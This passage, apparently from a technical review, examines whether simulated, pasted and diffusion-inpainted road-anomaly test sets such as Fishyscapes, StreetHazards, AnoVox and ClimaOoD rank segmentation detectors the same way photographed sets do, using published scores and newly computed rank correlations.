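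They also trained a generative network to redraw the frames in the style of Cityscapes or nuScenes, another collection of real driving data. The network receives the simulator's record of depth, surface direction and material for each pixel, which helps it to change the look of a scene without changing its geometry. It redraws the inserted object along with the street. The result is close to a controlled experiment on visual style, with the same objects in the same positions. Five detectors had the following AP:

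| Detector | Original CARLA | Cityscapes style | nuScenes style |
|---|---|---|---|
| SML | 67.4 | 38.4 | 25.8 |
| RPL | 64.7 | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| PEBAL | 52.5 | 32.5 | 35.9 |
| DenseHybrid | 38.1 | 45.0 | 34.0 |
| GMMSeg | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

SML, a refinement of maximum logit, ranks first on the original frames but third in the Cityscapes style and fourth in the nuScenes style. RPL, which trains on additional anomalous objects, ranks first in both styles. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical. Calculated from these scores, the correlation of the original ranking is 0.5 with the Cityscapes-style ranking and 0.4 with the nuScenes-style ranking. The ranking by FPR95 is more stable, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8.

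Five detectors are too few for precise estimates, but a fall from 67 to 26 for the same objects is large enough to suggest that the look of a simulator can affect which detector appears best. But the generative network may have made some objects more or less conspicuous, and Tian and colleagues do not make clear whether they retrained the segmentation models for each style. They did not test on photographs, so the experiment cannot show which of the three rankings is closest to the ranking on real roads.

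#### AnoVox and its definition of normality

AnoVox, by Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, defines what is normal, and therefore what counts as an anomaly, by what the training data contains instead of by a list of classes. The definition covers the recording car and its sensors, the places and weather it has encountered, and the other road users and their behaviour. They argue that only simulation can guarantee this kind of normality, because a huge collection of real recordings would almost certainly contain some unlabelled anomalies.

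The AnoVox scenes include traffic, and the automated scenarios place animals, household items and various odd objects near the centre of the lane. These objects caused traffic jams that kept the recording car from reaching them, so the software reroutes other vehicles and gives the recording car green lights. Rerouted vehicles behave slightly differently from those in training, so they have separate labels and can be left out of the score. AnoVox also includes a second type of anomaly, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes.

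Bogdoll and colleagues tested RbA, a camera-based detector that flags regions that don't fit any known class. Its FPR95 had been below 12 on photographed benchmarks. After training on normal AnoVox scenes, it had an AP of 0.7 and an FPR95 of 100 on the anomalies. When shown a cow, it flagged only parts of the outline. These results aren't comparable with the earlier ones because AnoVox evaluates cubes of space half a metre wide instead of pixels, which makes anomalies far rarer. Scores on the camera images were higher, but the paper doesn't give them.

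One explanation in the paper for RbA's poor result on AnoVox is that the same engine renders the anomalies and the training scenes, so an anomaly does not stand out by its visual style. If so, some of RbA's success elsewhere may have depended on style differences. But AnoVox also has many small objects and many frames with no anomaly, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

Genilotti and colleagues later obtained much better results on a sample of 1,850 AnoVox frames. They tested eight detectors, most of them developed to find defects in industrial products. The detectors learn what normal images look like without using class labels. The best pixel AP was 68. This does not prove that the detectors are better than RbA, because the sample covers only ten road scenes and the scoring uses pixels instead of cubes. The detectors compare image features with those of normal training images,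 much like the embedding methods whose scores fell when Fishyscapes improved its blending. They might therefore be detecting differences in 3D model quality, but the experiment has no imported normal objects to test this.

PatchCore, one of the eight detectors, separated frames with and without anomalies almost perfectly, but its pixel AP was at most 9. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its lack of information about position. Alternatively, something besides the object may distinguish the anomalous frames. Genilotti and colleagues did not test any of the detectors on photographs.

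### Checks against photographs

Bogdoll and colleagues acknowledge a gap between AnoVox and reality, and suggest style transfer as a way to narrow it. Liu and colleagues tested their method on CARLA-OOD and on two collections of real camera and lidar recordings, SemanticKITTI and nuScenes. The unknown objects in the real recordings were vehicles, which the team had excluded from the known classes during training, while those in CARLA-OOD were 34 unusual items placed in front of the car. The results show that the method can be used on both kinds of data, but a difference in score could come from the objects as easily as from the rendering.

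CARLA-WildLife allows a closer comparison with real video because Maag and colleagues built it to resemble Street Obstacle Sequences, their set of real videos in which a car approaches objects such as bags, umbrellas and toys. In both sets the objects are on the road, and only the drivable area counts towards the score. The rendered objects include dogs, balls, canoes and traffic cones. According to the 2023 survey, a newer version of the Unreal Engine makes these objects more realistic than those in StreetHazards, although the scenes contain no other vehicles or people.

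Maag and colleagues ran the same detector on both sets. Its segmentation model had learned from Cityscapes photographs, and it used outlier exposure with objects from COCO, a general photograph collection. The results were similar:

| Measure | Photographed | Rendered |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 85.6 | 79.5 |
| FPR95 | 1.26 | 1.38 |
| Objects that the system failed to track for at least 20% of their frames | 3 of 26 | 8 of 62 |

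This detector's performance did not collapse on the artificial scenes, even though its segmentation model had been trained on photographs. The rendering could explain the small difference in AP, but the two sets also contain different objects and may differ in anomaly prevalence.

Maag and colleagues also trained a false-alarm filter on one set and tested it on the other. The object-level score was higher when they trained on photographs and tested on renderings than the other way round. This may mean that a filter trained in simulation transfers less well to real roads, or that the rendered set was easier for the filter. The comparison used only one detector, so it cannot show whether the two sets would rank several detectors in the same order.

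## Objects painted in by generative models

Inpainting is meant to add objects to photos of real streets, as pasting does, but with the matching light and perspective of a rendered image. The makers of a test set need only a list of object names. But the model can paint the wrong object or alter the street, and a second program has to identify the pixels the object covers, so the labels are less certain.

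### How diffusion inpainting works

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having a network predict that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text prompt. For inpainting, the user also marks a region, and the software puts noise only there. The network uses the surrounding pixels as it fills the region.

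Stable Diffusion and similar models do this on a compressed version of the image. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, describe the process, which amounts to:

new image = decode(denoise(encode(photograph), region, prompt))

The decoder redraws the entire picture, so pixels outside the marked region change slightly too.

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, used the following steps to add objects to Cityscapes photographs:

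1. Choose a square box at random in the lower three quarters of the image, with sides between a quarter and half of the image's height.
2. Crop a square one and a half times as wide around it, so that the model sees some of the street, and resize the crop to 512 × 512 pixels.
3. Fill the box with noise, leave the surrounding strip intact, and denoise with the prompt "A photo of an [object]".
4. Resize the crop and put it back.
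5. Add some noise to the result and denoise it again to hide the seam.

Cityscapes photographs are 1,024 pixels high, so the crops are 384 to 768 pixels wide. The largest crops lose fine detail when the software shrinks them to 512 pixels, and enlarging them does not restore it.

### Placing Objects in Context

*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) chooses the position more carefully. It finds the road by giving the prompt "the road" to Grounded Segment Anything, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, and then picks a region of random size there. Only birds can appear anywhere. Human judges found the guided position more realistic in 43% of image pairs and a random position more realistic in 18%, with no clear preference in the rest. Road covers much of a Cityscapes image, so many random positions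 are also plausible.

Stable Diffusion then fills the region. It partly adjusts the size to the object, making a bird smaller than a garbage bin in the same region, but objects tend to fill the space. Grounded Segment Anything searches the inpainted region for the object by name and returns its mask. If it finds nothing, the pipeline discards the image.

Finally, the software blends the new picture with the original photograph, using a softened version of the mask. This restores details the generator had altered, such as lane markings, but keeps some of the shadow next to the object. De Jorge and colleagues also tried running a generative model over the whole image to improve the blending, but judges preferred the result in only 4% of cases. In 25%, it added artifacts that clearly reduced realism, such as illegible street signs.

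The team built three test sets from photographs in Cityscapes, IDD (streets in India) and ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night). All three use the same 25 types of anomaly, including strollers, dumped sofas, sheep and crocodiles. The team also inpainted known objects, such as cars and people. This is a stricter control than the pasted cars in Fishyscapes Web, because the known objects come from the same generator as the anomalies.

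De Jorge and colleagues tested the same detectors on inpainted and photographed anomalies. The table shows two of these detectors, RPL and Mask2Anomaly, after outlier exposure with pasted objects. Mask2Anomaly classifies whole regions instead of single pixels. RoadAnomaly is a set of 60 photographs.

| Test set | Type of anomaly | AP, Mask2Anomaly | AP, RPL | FPR95, Mask2Anomaly | FPR95, RPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
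| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Photographed | 64.5 | 58.4 | 13.1 | 3.2 |
| RoadAnomaly | Photographed | 78.9 | 59.2 | 18.5 | 27.1 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Photographed | 94.7 | 78.3 | 3.3 | 18.1 |
| RoadObstacle21 | Photographed | 94.8 | 94.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cityscapes | Inpainted | 93.9 | 88.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| IDD | Inpainted | 85.5 | 78.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| ACDC | Inpainted | 72.8 | 65.4 | 6.2 | 2.6 |

Mask2Anomaly has the higher AP on all seven sets. By FPR95, it is slightly better on the inpainted Cityscapes images but much worse on Lost and Found, the photographed set whose streets most resemble Cityscapes. Two detectors are too few to judge a ranking.

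De Jorge and colleagues instead defend their test sets by pointing out that outlier exposure greatly improved detectors on the inpainted images, as it did on photographs. For example, Mask2Anomaly's AP rose from 35.4 to 93.9 on the inpainted Cityscapes images and from 36.8 to 64.5 on the photographs in Lost and Found. This shows that the inpainted images can reveal a large improvement, but not that they would rank two good detectors correctly.

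### Agreement across many models

In a much broader comparison, Loiseau and colleagues generated 23,040 images from 42 object names and picked 656 by hand for realism. They then tested 40 segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on both these images and the RoadAnomaly21 photographs. Each network's anomaly score came from either the maximum logit or the entropy of its class probabilities.

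On the 656 selected images, the Pearson correlation with results on photographed anomalies was about 0.8 for each of several metrics, including FPR95. It was somewhat weaker on the full set. Pearson correlation compares the values themselves instead of their ranks.

This is good evidence that inpainted anomalies can separate strong networks from weak ones. But the 40 networks range from small, older models to modern transformers, which makes a high correlation easier to get. They also all used the same two anomaly scores, so the result gives little evidence about whether the images would correctly rank different detection methods, such as RPL and Mask2Anomaly.

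Loiseau and colleagues also inpainted cars as a control. The networks responded to them much as they did to real cars, and very differently than to inpainted unknown objects, so generated pixels alone did not make these networks uncertain. The control did not cover embedding methods, which reacted most to the blending in Fishyscapes.

The BRAVO challenge, a competition for segmentation models, reused the 656 images. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) report in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* that submissions' scores on these images correlated at 0.69 with their scores on photographed anomalies. However, the score on the inpainted images also includes how well a model segments the normal parts of the scene, and it correlated more strongly, at 0.74, with scores on ordinary night photographs, where the challenge did not measure anomaly detection.

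### ClimaOoD

*ClimaOoD* generates the street as well as the object. Stable Diffusion draws a new street from a prompt describing the weather, place and time of day, and from a semantic map, which gives the class of every pixel in a scene. An add-on called ControlNet keeps the drawing aligned with the map, so the same layout can appear in sunshine or snow.

To place an object, the software samples 64 boxes in drivable areas and scales them for perspective. A network learns to propose positions from these boxes. The scaling rule sets a box's height to *H*/*y*, where *H* is the image height and *y* is the box's vertical position. This makes nearer objects larger only if *y* is measured from the bottom of the image. Even then the rule is approximate, because on a flat road an object's apparent height is proportional to how far its base is below the horizon.

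An inpainting model fills the chosen box, guided by the object's name and a description of the scene such as "Tunnel, Rainy, Daytime". Grounded Segment Anything extracts the mask, and a light round of noising and denoising smooths the border.

The full collection has 10,230 images with 93 types of object. It covers clear, cloudy, rainy, foggy, snowy and night scenes in six kinds of place, including tunnels and petrol stations. Its makers selected 1,200 of these images by hand as a test set, favouring clear annotations, realistic anomalies and a balance of scenes and weather. Anyone who trains on the full collection would need to remove the test images first. For the benchmark, the makers used the official versions of three detectors already mentioned and of UNO, which adds an explicit class for unknown objects.

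The *ClimaOoD* paper says that average FPR95 rose from 7.8% in clear weather to 11.0% in adverse weather. Its detailed results do not support these figures. Averaged over the six kinds of place, they are:

| Detector | AP, clear | AP, adverse | FPR95, clear | FPR95, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 79.8 | 78.4 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| RPL | 78.9 | 77.5 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 59.8 | 58.5 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
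| RbA | 49.8 | 48.1 | 23.6 | 25.3 |
| Mean of the four | 67.1 | 65.6 | 14.5 | 15.4 |

Every detector did worse in adverse weather in every kind of place, but AP never fell by more than 2 points. Tunnels had a larger effect. In clear weather, RbA's AP was 40 in tunnels and at least 50 everywhere else.

How the makers chose the images may partly explain the small effect of weather. An object hidden by fog or darkness is unlikely to have a clear annotation, so the makers may have dropped the hardest images. For *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 468 photographs of anomalies from the internet, 218 of them in adverse weather. Running the four detectors on these photographs would help to show whether the generated weather is too easy, but *ClimaOoD* does not report such a test.

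It does report results on four other photographed sets, so the rankings can be compared by AP:

| Detector | ClimaOoD | Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 79.1 | 74.5 | 87.2 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
| RPL | 78.2 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 88.5 | 96.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 59.2 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 95.5 | 92.8 |
| RbA | 49.0 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 98.4 |
| Spearman correlation with ClimaOoD | – | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

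RbA comes last on ClimaOoD and first on three of the four photographed sets. An engineer who chose a detector from the ClimaOoD results would have rejected RbA. But with only four detectors, the correlations are very imprecise, and results on the photographed sets also differ from each other, with correlations ranging from −0.6 to 0.8.

The two inpainted benchmarks also rank RPL and Mask2Anomaly differently. RPL is 19 points ahead on ClimaOoD but behind on all three of de Jorge and colleagues' sets. The two teams may have used different versions of the detectors, since they also report different scores on the same photographs.

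As evidence of realism, *ClimaOoD* reports correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 between model uncertainty on its images and on the photographs in RoadAnomaly21. Without the perspective rule, the correlations fall to 0.77 and 0.79. However, the AP rankings of the four detectors on the two datasets have a correlation of 0.0, so similar uncertainty evidently does not ensure a similar ranking. This may be because AP depends on how well a detector's scores separate anomalous pixels from normal ones, and the normal pixels in ClimaOoD are generated.

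### Label errors and giveaway cues

Inpainting can produce both giveaway cues and label errors. Giveaway cues usually make a detector look better than it is, while label errors usually make it look worse because correct predictions are scored as wrong.

#### Wrong objects

If the generator paints empty road or a known object instead of the requested anomaly, normal pixels can end up labelled as anomalous. Painting a panda instead of a koala doesn't invalidate the score, because both are unknown. Some prompts make label errors more likely. Loiseau and colleagues' list includes "baby", although a baby is a person, which is a known class. De Jorge and colleagues' list includes "trolley", which could also produce a tram.

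Automatic checks catch many failures but can also reject good images. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, had people label 1,000 inpainted everyday photographs and compared the labels with the output of several object detectors. GroundingDINO, the detector used by Grounded Segment Anything, was right 96% of the time when it reported the requested object, but it found only 39% of the successfully inpainted objects. A pipeline that relies on such a check would keep few images with missing objects, but it would discard most of its good images and probably keep the ones whose objects are easiest to recognise.

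A newer generator may not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that the more recent models Flux and Qwen Image put more weight on visual quality and were less able to paint out-of-place objects, which anomalies often are.

#### Wrong masks

Small mask errors can badly distort FPR95. Suppose 8% of the pixels labelled anomalous are really road. A perfect detector, which scores every true anomalous pixel above every road pixel, finds only 92% of the labelled pixels before it starts flagging road. To reach 95%, it must flag three eighths of the mislabelled road pixels. If these score like any other road, it also flags three eighths of the normal pixels, so its FPR95 rises from 0 to 37.5%, while its AP stays above 92%.

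#### Changes to the background

A generator can also change the street around the object. If it paints a second dog outside the mask, the dog is mislabeled. If it distorts a lane marking, the label is still correct, but a detector that reacts to the distortion will raise a false alarm. Restoring the original pixels around the object, as de Jorge and colleagues do, largely prevents both problems.

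#### Generator fingerprints

The encoder and decoder leave a subtler trace, mainly by removing fine camera noise. Nebioglu and colleagues studied this trace with classifiers that detect AI-generated images, using Cityscapes photographs among others. One classifier flagged 1% of real photographs as fake, but 91% after the photographs had passed through the encoder and decoder with nothing painted in. It flagged 89% of ordinary inpainted images, but only 11% after the researchers restored the original background.

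If this fingerprint covers the whole image evenly, a detector cannot use it to locate the object. It does make the normal street look slightly different from the training photographs, which could cause false alarms. Restoring the original background removes that difference, but then the object is the only part of the picture without normal camera noise, and the fingerprint becomes a giveaway cue. When Nebioglu and colleagues showed classifiers only the inpainted regions, accuracy ranged from below chance to 88%, so some classifiers could detect traces there.

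The best remedy is probably to inpaint known objects as well, as de Jorge and colleagues did. Another is to avoid using a generator. *LARAD* (2026) makes training images by moving objects from the background of Cityscapes photographs onto the road, so the objects have the same texture as the rest of the scene. A test set made this way would have no generator fingerprint, but it could contain only objects that appear in Cityscapes.

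#### Selection by the makers

Manual selection reduces both kinds of error. Loiseau and colleagues removed images with obvious colour mismatches or incomplete objects, such as an animal's head without a body, and agreement with photographs improved. But whoever selects the images also decides how difficult the test is. The 656 images are under 3% of those generated, and the ClimaOoD test set is about 12% of its collection. Also publishing detector scores for the rejected images would show how much the results depend on the selection.

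### Generative driving simulators

Generative driving simulators extend this approach from single images to video, and a user could request a rare object without building a 3D model of it. The same errors can occur in every frame, and the object may also change shape between frames. Realistic-looking video alone would not show that such a simulator ranks detectors correctly. Its developers would need accurate masks and a comparison with photographed anomalies, like the one by Loiseau and colleagues but covering different detection methods as well as different networks.

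## How closely synthetic and photographed tests ranked the same methods

An unrealistic test set can still rank detectors correctly, and the ranking is what matters to someone choosing between them. Critics of synthetic test sets often point to a gap between them and real driving. Xia and colleagues describe such a gap for Fishyscapes Static and StreetHazards, and Genilotti and colleagues list the artificial anomalies in Fishyscapes as a limitation. Several papers score the same methods on synthetic and photographed anomalies, so the two rankings can be compared. The coefficients below are new calculations from those published scores.

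### Eleven methods from 2019

Spearman's coefficient compares ranks. To calculate it, order the methods by their score on each test, give the best one rank 1, and find the difference *d* between each method's two ranks. For *n* methods without ties, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

If both tests rank the methods in the same order, every *d* is zero and ρ is 1. Tied methods each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

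Blum and colleagues published the first results for Fishyscapes in 2019, with eleven method variants besides random guessing. They had the following AP on the photographs of Lost and Found and on the pasted images of Static:

| Method | AP, Lost and Found | AP, Static | Rank, Lost and Found | Rank, Static | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet network | 34.3 | 31.3 | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| Void classifier | 10.3 | 45.0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
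| Dropout | 9.8 | 48.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Embedding density, weighted layers | 4.7 | 57.2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Embedding density, minimum over layers | 4.3 | 62.1 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Nearest neighbours, density | 3.5 | 44.0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Embedding density, single layer | 3.0 | 40.9 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 15.4 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Softmax confidence | 1.8 | 12.9 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Softmax entropy, trained on void pixels | 1.7 | 27.5 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
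| Nearest neighbours, relative to the predicted class | 0.8 | 15.8 | 11 | 9 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 78, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 78 / (11 × 120) = 0.65. The eleven methods form 55 pairs, and in 39 of them the same method is better on both tests. Choosing the method with the higher Static score from a random pair would therefore select the worse one on Lost and Found about 29% of the time.

The agreement comes almost entirely from the weaker methods. The same four methods take the last four places on both tests, but the top five on Lost and Found rank in reverse order on Static. The minimum-over-layers detector is first on Static and fifth on Lost and Found, while the Dirichlet network is seventh on Static and first on Lost and Found. In 2019, Static would have helped an engineer rule out softmax confidence, but it would have been misleading about which detector to use instead.

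Blum and colleagues thought the Dirichlet network did well on the photographs because it could distinguish anomalies from streets that merely looked unfamiliar. But by 2021, the Fishyscapes team was describing the network's results on successive versions of Fishyscapes Web as very inconsistent, and suspected that the network had overfitted to certain types of object.

All these scores are out of date. The best AP in the table is 34 on Lost and Found and 62 on Static, whereas recent detectors reach over 90 on both.

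### How much the coefficient depends on the choice of methods

The coefficient of 0.65 is imprecise because it comes from only eleven methods. A rough 95% interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.9 if the methods were independent examples of all possible detectors. Several are variants of the same idea, so this interval is probably too narrow.

The choice of methods and score also makes a large difference. The following table gives the correlation of each pasted set with Lost and Found, including the March and June 2019 versions of Web:

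| Methods and score | Static | Web, March 2019 | Web, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11, AP | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Without the Dirichlet network, AP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Without softmax entropy trained on void pixels, AP | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Best variant from each of 6 families, AP | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 10 methods with a published FPR95, FPR95 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Static, the Dirichlet network alone contributes 36 of the 78 points in the sum, and leaving it out raises the coefficient to 0.78. Keeping only the best variant from each of the six families (softmax scores, training on void pixels, dropout, Dirichlet networks, nearest neighbours and embedding density) instead lowers the coefficient to 0.20. This is arguably the fairer comparison for someone choosing between kinds of detector, because three versions of embedding density no longer count as separate successes.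 But it depends even more heavily on the Dirichlet network.

The rankings by FPR95 on Static and Lost and Found have a correlation of about 0.5. The minimum-over-layers detector's rank differs most, from third of ten on Static (FPR95 of 17.4) to ninth on Lost and Found (47.2).

### A natural experiment with better blending

The team improved the blending between the March and June 2019 versions of Web to make the pasted objects less conspicuous, while the photographs in Lost and Found stayed the same. If giveaway cues had distorted the March ranking, the June ranking should agree better with the photographs. The correlation did rise, from 0.51 to 0.69.

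However, the modest rise in correlation depends on very few methods. Without the Dirichlet network, the correlation rises only from 0.71 to 0.73. That network's AP rose sharply between the two versions, but it is not an embedding method, so removing blending artifacts does not obviously explain its improvement. When softmax entropy trained on void pixels is left out instead, the correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.95.

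The FPR95 results fit the blending explanation better. The correlation rises from 0.52 to 0.84 entirely because of the minimum-over-layers detector. Without it, the correlation falls slightly, from 0.83 to 0.78. This detector, which also lost the most AP when the blending improved, had the second-lowest FPR95 in March but ranked ninth of ten in June, the same as on Lost and Found.

One would expect this change if the March images had inflated the score of a detector that reacted to the pasting. But it is a change in one detector, and the team also replaced the objects between the two versions. The five embedding variants use features from the same segmentation network, so their scores are likely to move together and provide much less evidence than five independent observations. The experiment suggests that better blending made the ranking more realistic, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate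 of how much.

### StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly

Hendrycks and colleagues tested six methods on both the rendered anomalies of StreetHazards and the photographed motorcycles, trains and bicycles of BDD-Anomaly. The methods include the background probability, an autoencoder and a confidence branch. The autoencoder compresses and redraws the image, and flags pixels that it redraws badly. The confidence branch is an extra output that learns to estimate how reliable the network's prediction is.

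| Method | AP, StreetHazards | AP, BDD-Anomaly | FPR95, StreetHazards | FPR95, BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 10.6 | 5.4 | 26.5 | 14.0 |
| Dropout | 7.5 | 4.3 | 79.4 | 16.6 |
| Softmax confidence | 6.6 | 3.7 | 33.7 | 24.5 |
| Background | 4.5 | 1.1 | 69.0 | 40.1 |
| Autoencoder | 2.2 | 0.7 | 91.7 | 74.1 |
| Confidence branch | 1.5 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 25.6 |

The correlation is 0.66 by both AP and FPR95. Hendrycks and colleagues also report AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one, and by that score the correlation is 0.77. With six methods, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.66 or more about 9% of the time, so these figures are weak evidence by themselves.

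Maximum logit leads by every score on both the rendered StreetHazards test and the photographed BDD-Anomaly test, whereas the best method differed between tests in the Fishyscapes results. Some other methods rank differently on the two tests. The confidence branch has the lowest AP on StreetHazards but the third highest on BDD-Anomaly. Dropout is second by AP on both, but its FPR95 is 79.4 on the renderings and 16.6 on the photographs. An engineer who wanted few false alarms would have rejected dropout after the rendered test but shortlisted it after the photographed one.

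Unlike the comparison with Lost and Found, the comparison with BDD-Anomaly involves separate training images for each test set, simulated for StreetHazards and photographed for BDD-Anomaly. The results therefore show whether a method works about as well when retrained on another kind of data, but not whether a simulator can predict how a particular trained detector will behave on real streets.

#### Closely related methods

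*Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) offers a larger comparison on the same two sets. It introduces MOoSe, which gives a segmentation network several output heads that take in different amounts of the surrounding scene. When the heads disagree about a pixel, its anomaly score rises. The paper compares MOoSe with a single network, an ensemble of heads and an ensemble of whole networks. It combines each of these with softmax confidence, entropy and maximum logit, which makes 12 variants. The correlations between StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly are as follows:

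| Segmentation network | By AP | By FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| PSPNet | 0.93 | −0.11 |

The rankings on the two tests agree almost perfectly by AP. The variants are closely related, and on both tests maximum logit and entropy mostly beat softmax confidence, and MOoSe mostly beats a single network. The rankings by FPR95 show practically no agreement, mainly because of maximum logit. With DeepLabV3, for example, a single network using maximum logit has the highest FPR95 of the 12 variants on StreetHazards, 23.3, but the third lowest on BDD-Anomaly, 15.6. On StreetHazards, 11 of the 12 values are between 19.9 and 23.3, so small differences can change the order.

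The MOoSe paper also reports six of these combinations on Lost and Found, using a different segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. Their order correlates at 0.94 with their order in the DeepLabV3 results on StreetHazards, both by AP and by FPR95. The six combinations are the three anomaly scores with and without MOoSe, so the correlation mainly shows that the improvement from MOoSe carried over from rendered objects to photographed ones.

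Results on a synthetic test can match those on one photographed set but not another. In *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023), ensembles of whole networks had an FPR95 of 30 on the synthetic StreetHazards and 29 on the photographed BDD-Anomaly, but 91 on RoadAnomaly, which is also photographed. The training data may have differed as well.

### Newer detectors on the public Static images

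Most later papers test on Fishyscapes, and many report results on the public validation images instead of the hidden ones. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) collects results for 12 detectors and adds those of its own method, which looks for gaps in the area that a segmentation network recognises as road. The method then uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether the object in each gap resembles a known class. The method needs no additional training.

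| Detector | Outlier exposure | AP, Static | AP, Lost and Found | Rank, Static | Rank, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 95.2 | 69.4 | 1 | 4 |
| RPL | Yes | 92.5 | 70.6 | 2 | 2 |
| PEBAL | Yes | 92.1 | 58.8 | 3 | 8 |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 76.2 | 69.8 | 4 | 3 |
| RbA, with outlier exposure | Yes | 75.5 | 70.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Meta-OoD | Yes | 72.9 | 41.3 | 6 | 9 |
| SynBoost | No | 66.4 | 60.6 | 7 | 7 |
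| Yan and Elger | No | 65.4 | 67.4 | 8 | 5 |
| RbA | No | 59.1 | 61.0 | 9 | 6 |
| Maskomaly | No | 53.1 | 17.2 | 10 | 12 |
| SML | No | 48.7 | 36.6 | 11 | 10 |
| Maximum logit | No | 28.0 | 18.8 | 12 | 11 |
| Softmax confidence | No | 14.2 | 6.0 | 13 | 13 |

The correlation is 0.77 by both AP and FPR95, higher than in 2019. As before, much of it comes from the gap between weak and strong detectors. Among the seven detectors without outlier exposure, whose AP on Static ranges from 14 to 66, the correlation is 0.79. Among the six with outlier exposure, it is 0.14, so Static results are a poor guide to which of them would do best on Lost and Found. Yan and Elger attribute the lead of these six on Static to its pasted objects.

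The size of an improvement on synthetic images can also be a poor guide to its size on photographs. Yan and Elger built their detector on Maskomaly, and their additions raised AP by 12 points on Static but by 50 on Lost and Found. When they also supplied CLIP with descriptions of unknown objects, such as "an unexpected object on the road", AP on Lost and Found rose to 75.0, the highest in the comparison, while AP on Static did not change. Using this version instead of the basic one lowers the correlation between the two sets from 0.77 to 0.66.

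#### Agreement with other photographs

Yan and Elger give results for many of the same detectors on three more photographed sets, and Static agrees less well with these than with Lost and Found:

| Photographed set | Detectors in common | Correlation with Static, by AP |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 13 | 0.77 |
| RoadAnomaly | 12 | 0.56 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 9 | 0.40 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 9 | 0.23 |

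For the nine detectors that have results on the last two sets, the correlation between Static and Lost and Found is still 0.78, so the smaller number of detectors does not explain the difference. One possible reason for the difference is that Lost and Found is the photographed set most similar to Static, since its makers used the same camera setup as Cityscapes.

PEBAL, which trains on pasted objects, shows that a high score on Static can mislead. Its AP is 92 on Static but only 10 on the validation images of RoadObstacle21. Excluding PEBAL raises the correlation between the two sets from 0.40 to 0.81. The small size of the validation set probably doesn't explain PEBAL's low score, because *OoDDINO* (2025) lists an AP of 5.0 for it on the full RoadObstacle21 test.

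Only embedding density has a lower AP on that test, at 0.8, although it led the hidden Static test in 2019. So two detectors that once did very well on pasted objects have the lowest scores among the 14 published results that *OoDDINO* lists for photographed obstacles.

#### Mixed scores

Comparisons that collect scores from several papers are also weaker because the scores may not refer to the same images. Yan and Elger give Mask2Anomaly an AP of 69.4 on Lost and Found and *LARAD* gives it 46.0, but both papers list an AP of 95.20 and an FPR95 of 0.82 on Static. At least one of the papers has probably combined a score on public images with one on hidden images. If Yan and Elger's comparison should have used the lower score, the correlation between Static and Lost and Found would fall from 0.77 to 0.64.

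The detectors also use different segmentation networks, and newer networks are generally better. Rankings on any two test sets may therefore agree partly because better segmentation helps on both, and not only because of the quality of the anomaly scores.

### Is Fishyscapes Static saturated?

For the best detectors, Static has little room left. *LARAD*, from July 2026, reports the highest AP so far among these papers, 98.0, and compares it with three earlier detectors:

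| Detector | AP, Static | AP, Lost and Found | FPR95, Static | FPR95, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 97.97 | 77.81 | 0.04 | 11.58 |
| UNO | 95.80 | 74.80 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 95.20 | 46.04 | 0.82 | 4.36 |
| SML | 48.67 | 36.55 | 16.75 | 14.53 |

UNO and Mask2Anomaly differ by 0.6 AP points on Static and by almost 29 on Lost and Found. The gap on Static is too small to mean much, at least if the scores come from the public set, which has only 30 images. If each image contains one object of average size, missing a single object would lower AP by about 3 points. In March 2026, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* reported a similarly small gain on Static, improving on Mask2Anomaly's AUROC by 0.4 points to reach 98.7.

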